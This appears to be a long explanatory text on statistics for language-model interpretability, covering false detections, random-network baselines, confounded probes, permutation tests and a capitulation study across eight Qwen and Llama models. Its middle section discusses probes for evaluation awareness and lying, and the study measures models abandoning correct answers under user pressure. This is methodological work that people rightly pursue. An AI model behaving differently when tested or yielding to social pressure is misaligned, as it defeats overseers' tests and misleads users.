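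*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) used a scan of a dead salmon to show how running many tests can produce false detections. A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one. If noise passes the test once in a thousand times, about 130 voxels will pass in a brain with no activity. Bennett wanted the minority of researchers who did not correct for this to start doing so.

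At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, searching a dictionary of 16,384 sparse-autoencoder directions in a language model would yield about 16 false detections for any property, even a meaningless one. Choosing the best of 28 layers also creates 28 chances for a false detection, though these are far from independent because neighbouring layers are so similar. The standard remedy is to make the threshold stricter as the number of candidates grows.

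Comparisons are harder to count when the researcher notices a pattern after looking at the data. In their pilot, Aamir and Bin Adil found that Qwen sometimes withdrew a correct answer without giving another. This happened in 5 of the 24 conversations where the user said that everyone else disagreed, and in none of the other 72. The difference was significant at p < 0.001 and had a plausible explanation, since that scripted line ended by asking the model to double-check. In the full run, Qwen withdrew its answer in 9 of 636 conversations, and only 2 of the 9 followed that line. A p-value like this one is valid only if the researcher chose the comparison in advance, and three other lines and many other patterns could have caught Aamir and Bin Adil's attention.

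### Features in networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson of the dead salmon fMRI study to neural networks. It defines a dead salmon as a system that is known to contain no relevant mechanism but for which a full analysis still returns an explanation. Its simplest example is BERT, a 2018 language model, with all its weights set at random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network and tested whether the main directions of variation at each layer correlated with the review's sentiment. Several did at p < 0.05. Correcting for multiple comparisons should remove these correlations. But a simple probe also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences better than random guessing, and that result is not due to chance.

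A probe can succeed on a random network because the network's activations still depend on the input words. "Terrible" and "wonderful" enter as different vectors, and random layers scramble them without making them the same. The probe only has to learn which scrambled vectors go with bad reviews.

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or an uncorrected search. Overfitting and many comparisons both belong here.
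- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between quantity and claim: the researcher measures one thing and reports another, such as "the network computes sentiment" when the evidence is that a probe can read it.

The authors consider non-identifiability the deepest of these problems. Their example is again an OR gate, in which A and B both copy the input, so a circuit with either one alone fits perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because these two are the same size, and neither does collecting more data of the original kind. An extra intervention does help. If the researcher forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with B alone predicts 0.

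For the mismatch, they propose a test against random networks. The researcher trains a probe on the real model, then trains the same kind of probe on B copies with random weights, and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly outperformed the random copies. The third test used Pythia-160m, a small open language model, to see whether a probe could predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. This time the random copies kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the network's input. The embeddings alone explained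 about 45% of the variation in location, and after passing through random layers they still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better, so training had added something, but comparing them only with guessing would have greatly overstated how much, because much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

Despite the sentiment result, BERT may have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and a more sensitive test might have detected it.

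### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem, because their features come with descriptions that seem to make sense. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the ordinary trained model;
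- the model with its initial weights, before any training;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place;
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them with a standard automated method. A large language model (Llama-3.1-70B) read passages that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. The model then saw further passages with certain tokens marked, and judged from the description whether the feature activated on those tokens. The score is the AUROC of these judgments.

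In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained and randomised versions earned overlapping scores, while the control scored near chance. The 16 features that the paper details for the version with initial weights scored between 0.65 and 0.97, half of them above 0.85. In a fully randomised version, a feature that responds to the word "vegetables" scored 0.96. A high score does not even guarantee that the description is right. Another feature in that version was described as "polite expressions of gratitude" and scored 0.946, but its example passages have nothing to do with gratitude and instead share the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir".

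Heap and colleagues suggest an explanation that follows from the way sparse autoencoders work. Suppose that the vectors entering the network are already sparse sums, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with one direction for "vegetables", one for "security" and so on. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

W(f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …) = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂) + …

The multiplication changes the features' directions but not their strengths, so an autoencoder can recover the same features from the output. Real layers do more than multiply, but in toy experiments, small random networks with a nonlinear step also kept this structure and sometimes made their inputs look even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in full-sized transformers.

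In the random versions, most features responded to a single token or a handful of tokens at every layer. In the trained versions, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these broad features still had accurate descriptions. The automated score did not reflect this difference because single-word features are the easiest to describe. In small models, the random versions scored further below the trained ones. In earlier work with chess games instead of text, sparse autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. So the finding is about average scores on language data, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that features from trained models are meaningless.

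It is debatable whether the "vegetables" feature is a false detection. The random network's activations do differ when the word appears, and the autoencoder has correctly identified how, but that difference reflects structure in the input. The detection is false only if a researcher presents the feature as something the model learned or computes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the same view of its parts-of-speech result, and recommends reporting how much the trained model adds to the random baseline instead of labeling the result real or spurious.

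The paper also calls a comparison with random networks "a low bar". Passing it shows that training changed what a probe can read, but not that the label is correct or that the model uses the information. A network with trained embeddings and random layers shows what the layers contribute, while a fully random network shows what training as a whole contributes. But most of the baselines take little compute, and a feature that scores no higher in the trained model than in a random one is poor evidence of anything the model has learned.

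### Question difficulty and matched pairs

A search can pass all these checks and still find the wrong feature if the contrast is confounded, meaning that the two groups of prompts differ in something besides the property of interest. The search cannot distinguish the intended difference from the other one.

Difficulty is a likely confound for any behaviour that involves mistakes. A model may well give in more often on questions it was already unsure about, so the flips would include more hard questions than the holds. Difficulty is also easy to read from activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that linear probes could predict both how hard people find a question and how often the model gets it right, before the model had started its answer. A direction for difficulty would separate flips from holds on new questions too, so testing on held-out questions would not reveal the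 confound.

A direction found by a probe may have no effect on the model's behavior. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) trained probes that could read a problem's difficulty at every layer of four reasoning models. Shifting one model's activations two standard deviations along the probe's direction changed the probe's readings at later layers as expected, but not how long the model reasoned.

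Matched pairs remove this confound by comparing flips and holds within the same question. Aamir and Bin Adil used only questions that had produced at least one of each, and computed

u = average over questions of (mean of h over the question's flips − mean of h over its holds)

Matching subtracts the activations for holds from those for flips on the same question, so anything that is constant for a question cancels. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream is 0 for an easy question and 4 for a hard one, and carries no information about whether the model gives in. The easy question produces one flip and three holds, and the hard question produces three flips and one hold. Without matching, the coordinate averages 3 for flips and 1 for holds, so it appears to predict flips. With matching, the difference is 0 − 0 for the easy question and 4 − 4 for the hard one, so the coordinate no longer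 appears to predict flips.

Matching flips with holds on the same question shrinks the sample, which makes overfitting worse. Only 48 of the 90 questions available for fitting could be matched in Qwen, and 40 of 84 in Llama. Matching also controls only for what the pair has in common. Each question received each scripted objection once, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different objections, and a direction could pick up the wording of the objections. In the eight-model study, Aamir and Bin Adil found signs of this in the first layer, which is too early for a model to have determined whether it will change its answer.

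### Prompt wording

The wording of prompts can mislead probes for evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. This ability matters because tests would be worthless if a model behaved well only during them. The usual probe learns to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. But benchmark questions also look different, often with a fixed layout and lettered options, so the probe may be detecting their format instead.

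In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the purpose of a prompt from its format when probing Llama-3.1-8B. Devbunova had another model rewrite ordinary requests as benchmark-style questions, and used the opening lines of a conversational test as test prompts without the benchmark format. Devbunova trained one probe on the usual contrast between benchmark-format tests and ordinary requests, and a second on all four combinations of purpose and format. The percentages are the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

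| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test material | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the format. Devbunova had matched the prompts for length, so length was not the explanation, and rewriting requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect. The second probe's success is harder to interpret because its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts. It may have learned to recognise the sources instead of the purpose of the prompts.

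An obvious improvement is to keep the task the same and change only a sentence that says whether it is a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 such pairs, matched in style, length and topic, and says the probe is unlikely to have captured anything unrelated. Noël's *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use to make 36 contrasts around identical tasks. Two directions from the same contrast, fitted on different tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different contrasts averaged only 0.37. If all of them had captured the model's sense of being tested, the wording should have mattered much less.

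The prompts used to score these directions were also confounded by word choice. Noël could separate the test prompts from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993 using only counts of 725 words, without a language model. "Choice" and "would" pointed to a test, while "write" and "message" pointed to a real request. Noël also built directions with no content by randomly swapping the labels within each pair. These reached between 70% and 116% of the scores that an earlier study had published for four Qwen models, partly because the published score is the best over all layers, which is above chance even for noise. Noël concludes that such scores are weak evidence that models can tell when they are being tested, but does not conclude that they cannot.

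Researchers often collect lies by instructing the model to lie, so a probe trained to detect lying may learn to detect the instruction instead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested this by inserting responses that made no factual statement and so could not differ in truthfulness. Probes could still identify which instruction the model had received.

Some confounds come from the model rather than the prompt. When a model answers correctly, it usually also judges its answer to be correct, so a probe trained to detect correct answers may instead detect that judgment. Matching on the question does not separate the two. Lu's *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) collected cases where correctness and the model's judgment conflict, across four models with up to 14 billion parameters. Directions fitted on correctness often ranked wrong answers the model judged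 correct above right answers it judged wrong. When Lu estimated separate directions for the two properties, only the one for the model's judgment carried over between mathematics and factual recall in every model.

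## Setting the threshold for a detection

A search scores every candidate direction, and the researcher must choose the minimum score that counts as a detection. A higher threshold lets in less noise but misses more real features. The share of detections that are noise also depends on how many of the candidates are real, which nobody knows beforehand.

Suppose a search covers 1,000 candidate directions, of which 20 carry the property. A test at the 5% level with 80% power would pass about 16 of those 20, along with about 49 of the 980 that don't carry it. A test at the 0.1% level would pass about one of the 980, but its power might be only 50%, in which case it would pass about 10 of the 20.

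| Test | Real directions found | Real directions missed | False detections | Share of detections that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level, 80% power | 16 | 4 | 49 | 75% |
| 0.1% level, 50% power | 10 | 10 | 1 | 9% |

Most detections in the first row are false, even though each noise direction had only a one in twenty chance of passing, because noise directions far outnumber real ones. In *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, Colquhoun (2014) does the same calculation for 1,000 drug tests in which 10% of the drugs work. He gets 80 true detections and 45 false ones, so 36% of the detections are false. If half of the drugs worked, only 6% of the detections would be false.

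The better row depends on how the detections will be used. A shortlist of 65 directions with 16 real ones is quite good if each direction is then tested with an ablation that takes a minute, but if the list itself is the published finding, most of it is wrong. The ablations need a threshold too, because at the 5% level two or three of the 49 false directions would show an effect by chance.

### Shuffled labels

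To find out how often noise reaches a given score, a researcher needs scores that are known to come from noise. A permutation test produces them by shuffling the labels, so that "flip" and "hold", say, fall on the episodes at random, and then running the whole search again, including the fitting, the scoring on held-out examples and the choice of the best layer. Any separation that the search now finds is luck. Repeating this B times gives a null distribution. If k of the B shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, then

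p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

This is the formula that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies to networks with random weights. The added 1 stands for the real labelling. If the labels carry no information, the real labelling is just one more shuffle, so its score is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking and comes first with probability 1/(B + 1). With 20 shuffles, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048, however strong the direction is.

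Many researchers use k/B instead, but *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this produces too many false detections. With 20 shuffles and a cut-off of 0.05, k/B passes every result with k = 0 or k = 1. Pure noise gives one of these values with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, almost double the intended rate. The problem is worse in large searches. If a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will have k = 0 by luck, and so a p-value of exactly zero. No correction for multiple tests can remove them, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. With the same number of shuffles, a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features would produce about 25 such zeros.

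A minimum p-value of 0.048 is low enough for a single test at the 5% level, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, but too high to remain significant after correction for multiple tests. A threshold based on so few shuffles is also unstable. Aamir and Bin Adil used 20 shuffles for the directions in their eight-model study, and found that processing the questions in a different order moved the threshold by up to 0.02, even with the same random seed.

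The shuffle should break only the link being tested. Aamir and Bin Adil shuffled flips and holds within each question, so each question kept the same number of flips. If they had shuffled across questions, a direction that tracked only a question's difficulty could have scored above the null.

### Three corrections for a large search

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of candidates. For 1,000 candidates and an overall level of 5%, each candidate must reach p ≤ 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. The chance of even one false detection in the whole search is then at most 5%, whether or not the candidates are independent. With permutation tests, this method takes a lot of computation, because a p-value of 0.00005 requires at least 19,999 shuffles.

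The maximum statistic gives the same guarantee with a few hundred:

1. Shuffle the labels once, and score every candidate with these same shuffled labels.
2. Record only the highest score.
3. Repeat a few hundred times.
4. Accept a real candidate if its score is above 95% of the recorded maxima.

This method is standard in brain imaging, and *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains why it works. A search makes at least one false detection exactly when its highest noise score passes the threshold, so the threshold can be set from the distribution of the highest score alone. Since every candidate receives the same shuffle, the method also accounts for similarity among the candidates. If the 28 layers of a model were near copies of each other, the highest of 28 noise scores would be barely higher than a single one and the threshold would barely rise, whereas a Bonferroni correction would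 still divide the significance level by 28.

The third method allows some false detections but limits their share. The false discovery rate is the expected fraction of false detections among all detections. To keep it below a chosen level q, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with i × q/m. The researcher finds the last p-value that is within its limit and counts it and every p-value ranked before it as detections.

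*Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* has an example with ten genes. Its five smallest p-values are listed below, with the limits for an overall level of 5%.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.095 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

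Four genes pass at 0.05 without a correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg and two with Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg's looser guarantee is usually good enough for a shortlist of features that will all go on to ablation. If a paper rests on one best direction, the maximum statistic suits the claim better, because a limit on the average share of errors gives little assurance about that direction.

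The term "false discovery rate" causes some confusion because Colquhoun used it for the 36% in the drug example. In *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, Colquhoun (2015) concedes that this might have been a mistake. Corrections for multiple tests leave a single p-value unchanged, so they don't address the problem that a lone "significant" result is often false when real effects are rare.

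None of the three corrections helps with a confound. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish GPT-2-small's failures from its successes on 300 sentences of the "Mary and John" kind. They used Holm's method, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni, and 146 of 24,576 features passed. The strongest, labelled "cryptographic keys", was on average 56 times more active on failures than on successes. It had detected the word "keys", which was the object given in 45 of the sentences. The model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences but on only 19 of the other 255.

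When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature from those 45 sentences, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the feature was not what made the model fail, at least not by itself. They then generated new sentences with other random seeds, and the feature ranked first in only one of five runs. This may be partly because the next two features had scored almost as high, so which one ranked first was close to chance. "The keys" remained hard for the model in all five runs.

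### Mean plus two standard deviations

A common shortcut is to run a few shuffles and set the threshold at the mean of their scores plus two standard deviations. If the null scores follow a normal distribution, noise passes this threshold about 2.3% of the time. The shortcut is useful because 20 shuffles are enough for a rough estimate of the mean and standard deviation, but far too few to locate the top 2.3% directly.

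The shortcut goes wrong when the null has heavy tails, meaning that extreme scores are more common than in a bell curve. If 80% of shuffles give an AUROC of 0.5, 10% give 0.2 and 10% give 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.134 and the threshold is 0.77. One shuffle in ten passes, more than four times the intended rate. If the shares at 0.2 and 0.8 each rise to 15%, the standard deviation rises to 0.164 and the threshold to 0.83, so no shuffle passes. A real direction that scores 0.82 also fails, although it scores higher than every shuffle. The same rule can therefore be much too lenient or much too strict, and it is impossible to tell which from the mean and standard deviation alone.

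In Aamir and Bin Adil's scan of attention heads, the rule was too strict. It set a threshold of 0.924 for a head whose value of 0.840 had passed the maximum-statistic threshold. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* gives an example of thresholds that were too lenient. The researchers repeatedly divided normal mice into two groups and compared their brain activity, so every difference they found was false. Two methods that assume a bell curve should have produced a false detection in 5% of comparisons, but did so in 15% and 62%. Permutation tests always kept to the intended rate.

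With several hundred shuffles, the researcher can read the 95th percentile directly from the scores, without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution.

### Knockoffs for sparse-autoencoder features

Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and all the features at once. Another method keeps the labels intact and generates a synthetic counterpart for each feature, called a knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations with each other and with the other features as the originals do, but the researcher generates them without using the labels, so they can't carry any information about the labels that the originals lack. If a feature predicts the labels no better than its knockoff does, it is probably irrelevant to them.

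Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each with a label of positive or negative. The sparse autoencoder for layer 3 had 32,768 features, of which Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation and made a knockoff for each. A logistic regression then predicted the sentiment from all 1,024 together, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. Each feature's score was

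W = |weight of the original| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, and W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many useless features have strongly positive ones. For a target false discovery rate q, the threshold is the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

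If 40 features scored above 0.2 and three scored below −0.2, the ratio would be (3 + 1)/40 = 0.1, just low enough for q = 0.1. In the experiment, q = 0.1 gave a threshold of 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features passed. By the formula, at most 11 features scored below −0.158.

The guarantee is that, on average over many repetitions, at most 10% of the selected features are false, or about 13 in a list of this length. A single list may contain more, so Enkhbayar goes too far in suggesting that researchers can report "at most 10%" for this one.

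The guarantee also depends on knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the activations followed a multivariate normal distribution, but sparse-autoencoder activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the ten best features was active on only 5% of the sentences. It is unclear how much this mismatch raises the error rate, because Enkhbayar did not test the method on data with a known answer. Estimating the correlations also requires more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar had to remove the other 32,256 features before the test, and a rare but important feature could easily have been among them.

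The regression measures what a feature adds to the others, so two features that both track praise can make each other look redundant. A real but weak feature can also miss the threshold. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the 75% of features that failed are noise or spurious correlations therefore doesn't follow. The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the sentences used for fitting, so it is not much evidence that the selection works on new ones.

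Enkhbayar says that the method finds statistical association, not causal importance. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this limit in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Ordinary prompts show how the output varies along the directions in which the activations naturally vary. An ablation can push the activations in a direction that no prompt does, and two networks that behave identically on every prompt could respond to that push in opposite ways. A score computed from ordinary activations and outputs therefore cannot, in general, determine the size or even the sign of such an ablation's effect, however strictly the researcher controls the error rate.

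### Weak and strong detections

A low p-value does not mean a strong feature. When the labels carry no information, the AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples in the two groups. With 50 examples in each group this is 0.058, and with 5,000 in each it is 0.0058. An AUROC of 0.52 is a third of a standard deviation above chance in the small sample and 3.5 standard deviations above chance in the large one. The p-value in the large sample is below 0.001, but the direction still ranks a random pair of examples wrongly 48% of the time. With enough data, almost any direction that is even faintly related to the labels becomes significant.

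A validation gate therefore needs a minimum size as well as a comparison with the null. Aamir and Bin Adil's gate had both, with the minimum at an AUROC of 0.70. No statistical theory determines such a minimum. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) searched for the features behind subject–verb agreement and kept those whose estimated effect on the output exceeded a threshold, which was tuned to make the circuit small enough to annotate by hand. The resulting circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B, and each accounted for 21% of the model's performance on the task. The paper explains how the threshold was chosen, which readers need to know because the figure of 86 depends on how much people could annotate as well as on the structure of the model.

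Detections that only just pass tend to look stronger than they are. Suppose a direction's true AUROC is 0.65, measured values are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the gate is 0.70. The direction passes only when the measurement is at least 0.05 too high, which happens about 16% of the time, and the passing measurements average 0.73. Every reported AUROC for this direction is therefore an overestimate, because more accurate measurements fall below the gate. A direction with a true AUROC of 0.85 passes nearly every time, so its passing measurements still average about 0.85.

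Colquhoun shows the same effect in 100,000 simulated experiments with a true difference of 1.0 and 16 observations in each group. The 78% that reached p ≤ 0.05 had an average difference of 1.14. The exaggeration grows as power falls, because a low-powered experiment depends more on chance to reach significance. Choosing the best of many layers adds to the exaggeration. The usual remedy is to fix the direction and the layer, then measure the AUROC once more on new examples. A marginal detection will often fall below the threshold when remeasured, so it is better to do this before starting an ablation study.

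### Fixing the gate in advance

All the error rates so far assume that the researcher chose the test before seeing the scores. Suppose instead that the researcher tries up to five reasonable analyses, for example with different token positions or different rules for excluding unclear answers, and stops at the first one that passes. If the five are independent and each has a 5% chance of passing on noise, at least one will pass 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). A researcher can do this honestly, since each choice can seem sensible at the time, but the p-value in the paper doesn't account for the other attempts.

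Pre-registration prevents this by recording the hypotheses, the gate and the analysis before data collection. It also stops a researcher from lowering the gate to 0.68 because the best direction scored 0.69, or from adding data until something passes. Aamir and Bin Adil committed their pre-registration to a public repository. In the scan of attention heads, they found that the mean-plus-two-standard-deviations rule was rejecting heads for a bad reason, but by then they also knew that dropping it would turn three of their models from failures into passes. They kept the registered verdict as the main result and reported the verdict without the rule beside it.

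As that case shows, a threshold fixed in advance can still be a bad one. Pre-registration at least lets readers see that the researchers discovered the flaw after the fact, and what the result would have been with and without it.

### When the null itself is broken

A null distribution is itself a measurement, and it can fail while still giving a plausible number. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six failures, two of them involving the null, from a research programme on how models represent refusal and morality. The evidence for each failure comes from only one or two models, and the list includes only failures that somebody noticed.

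Both arose in a test of whether a direction lies inside a "moral subspace", the space spanned by three directions that separate texts by their moral content. The score is the length of a unit vector's projection onto the subspace, from 0 to 1. For the null, Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions with the same variances and correlations as the model's real activations. This was sensible because activations are far from evenly spread, and directions drawn evenly from the whole space would make the baseline unrealistically easy to beat.

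In Qwen2.5-7B, 95% of random directions scored 0.92 or less on this test, so a real direction would have had to score higher than that to stand out. The 95th percentile was 0.36 in Llama-3.1-8B. For the cosine similarity between two directions, the 95th percentile was 0.995 in Qwen, 0.90 in Llama and 0.26 in OLMo-3-7B. A few huge activations caused the high values. The dimension with the most variance accounted for 59% of the total in Qwen, 32% in Llama and 1.4% in OLMo.

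A toy example shows how one dimension can do this. The vectors (10, 1, 2) and (12, −2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Without the first coordinate they are (1, 2) and (−2, 1), which are perpendicular. When every random direction has a huge first coordinate, they all point nearly the same way, so a real similarity can't stand out against them. Two of Qwen's moral directions had a cosine similarity of 0.90, which is lower than the null's 0.995.

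The telltale sign is a null close to the highest possible score. Another is the participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions the activations effectively use:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one principal axis of the activations. The ratio is 10 when ten axes share the variance equally and close to 1 when a single axis dominates. It was 1.0 in Qwen, 1.5 in Llama and 43 in OLMo.

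Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is to divide each dimension by its standard deviation, for both the directions and the null, which raised the ratios to 39, 89 and 94. A second is to project out every dimension that holds more than 5% of the variance. For a model without the problem, the result should be the same before and after, as it was for OLMo. But the two remedies can give conflicting results. In one test, a refusal direction was above the controls after rescaling (0.20 against 0.10) but below them after the large dimensions were projected out (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). Rescaling can also flatten real structure along with the artefact. In such a case, Reblitz-Richardson recommends measuring at another token position or with another prompt format rather than trying to repair the null further.

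The second failure happened in OLMo, the model without huge dimensions. At the last token before the model's reply, the 95th percentile of the null was 0.557. The positive control used held-out moral directions, which should lie mostly inside the moral subspace, but they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below that percentile. Anyone who tested only a refusal direction there and got 0.3 would have concluded that refusal is unrelated to the moral subspace, when the test could not detect even a moral direction.

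Rescaling lowered the null only to 0.52, because there were too few effective dimensions. The participation ratio at that token was 14.7. A three-dimensional subspace is a large share of a space that small, so random directions overlap with it substantially by chance. Their typical score is √(3/14.7), or 0.45, compared with √(3/4,000), or 0.03, in a space of 4,000 dimensions.

If the positive control scores below the null, the test doesn't work at that position, and a low score there is not evidence of absence. Researchers can instead measure at another position, such as the words of the user's request, where OLMo's participation ratio was 40 or more, or compare two directions with each other without using the subspace. A low participation ratio suggests that the test may fail but doesn't prove it. GPT-OSS-20B had a ratio of 9.4 at the equivalent token, and its positive control still scored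 above the null (0.53 against 0.48).

A third failure in the note involved a gate with only a lower limit. Reblitz-Richardson split the refusal direction's strength in OLMo's residual stream into contributions from each head and MLP block, which should add up to the measured total. The gate required the sum to be at least 0.90 times that total, to catch missing contributions, so a sum of 3.05 times the total passed. The calculation had left out a step, because OLMo normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream. With that step included, the ratio was 0.9999, and the gate now also has an upper limit of 1.10.

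## Whether a stronger detection predicts a causal effect: a study of eight models

A validation gate is useful for causal work only if removing the directions that pass it is more likely to change a model's behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (Aamir and Bin Adil, November 2026) tested this for capitulation, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. Aamir and Bin Adil's earlier study included no ablation because both of its small models failed the gate. The new study applied the gate to eight models and ablated the direction in three. Its main conclusion is that directions that pass the gate by a wider margin are more likely to change behaviour when removed. The data show an effect in one model but are too limited to support that general rule.

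### The gate in eight models

The study used five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (B), and three Llama models, with 1B, 3B and 8B. Each model first answered 568 trivia questions, and Aamir and Bin Adil kept the questions where its answer contained a correct string. As in the earlier study, the user then objected to each of these answers in four separate conversations, once each with plain doubt, a claim of expertise, distress, and an appeal to what other people think. This time each kind of objection had five wordings instead of one, and a fixed rule determined which one was used for each question.

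Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged both answers and sorted the episodes into flips and holds. If a model withdrew its answer without giving another, the researchers counted this separately as an abandonment.

They fitted the directions on matched questions and scored them on held-out ones, as before. To pass the gate, a direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 and a score above the null threshold, which was the mean plus two standard deviations of the scores from 20 within-question shuffles.

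| Model | Questions with both a flip and a hold | AUROC | Null threshold | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | fail |
| Qwen-1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | fail |
| Qwen-3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | fail |
| Qwen-7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | pass |
| Qwen-14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | pass |
| Llama-1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | fail |
| Llama-3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | fail |
| Llama-8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | pass |

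Only the three largest models passed, but seven of the eight exceeded their null threshold, so a researcher who required only statistical significance would have reported a capitulation direction in almost every model. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a usable direction appears between 3B and 7B or 8B parameters. The AUROC jumped in Qwen and climbed gradually in Llama, but the Llama models are not independent because they share an ancestor. Qwen-14B may have scored below Qwen-7B because it rarely gave in, which left only 123 flips for fitting.

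The positive control again separated prompts with an objection from prompts without one, and it scored 1.000 in all eight models. Aamir and Bin Adil take this to mean that wherever the method found no direction, none was there. That is too strong, because the two kinds of prompt contain different words, and almost any working method would separate them. The control rules out a broken pipeline but doesn't show that the pipeline could find a faint direction.

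The researchers also predicted that, at every model size, objections would turn correct answers wrong more often than they turned wrong answers correct, but this was false. Qwen-0.5B flipped on 17.9% of its correct answers and corrected 3.6% of its wrong ones, while Qwen-14B flipped on 15.1% and corrected 22.9%. In Llama, the ratio of flips to corrections fell from 3.6 at 1B to 1.0 at 8B. Most of the change in Qwen came from the correction rate, which is less reliable than the flip rate. The first answers counted as wrong seem to be ones that contained a correct string but that the judge marked wrong. If the judge was mistaken about some of them, a model that repeated a correct answer could count as having corrected itself.

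### The three ablations

Aamir and Bin Adil projected the direction out of the residual stream at every layer, at three points in each block, and tested the models on questions they had not used to fit the direction. The ablation can also change a model's first answer, so they counted only the questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the ablation. They computed the 95% intervals by resampling whole questions.

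| Model | AUROC | Questions | Flips before | Flips after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.778 (pass) | 150 | 17.8% | 13.0% | −4.8 [−8.3, −1.2] |
| Llama-8B | 0.710 (pass) | 177 | 21.2% | 22.6% | +1.4 [−2.0, +4.8] |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.632 (fail) | 97 | 24.0% | 21.9% | −2.1 [−5.9, +2.1] |

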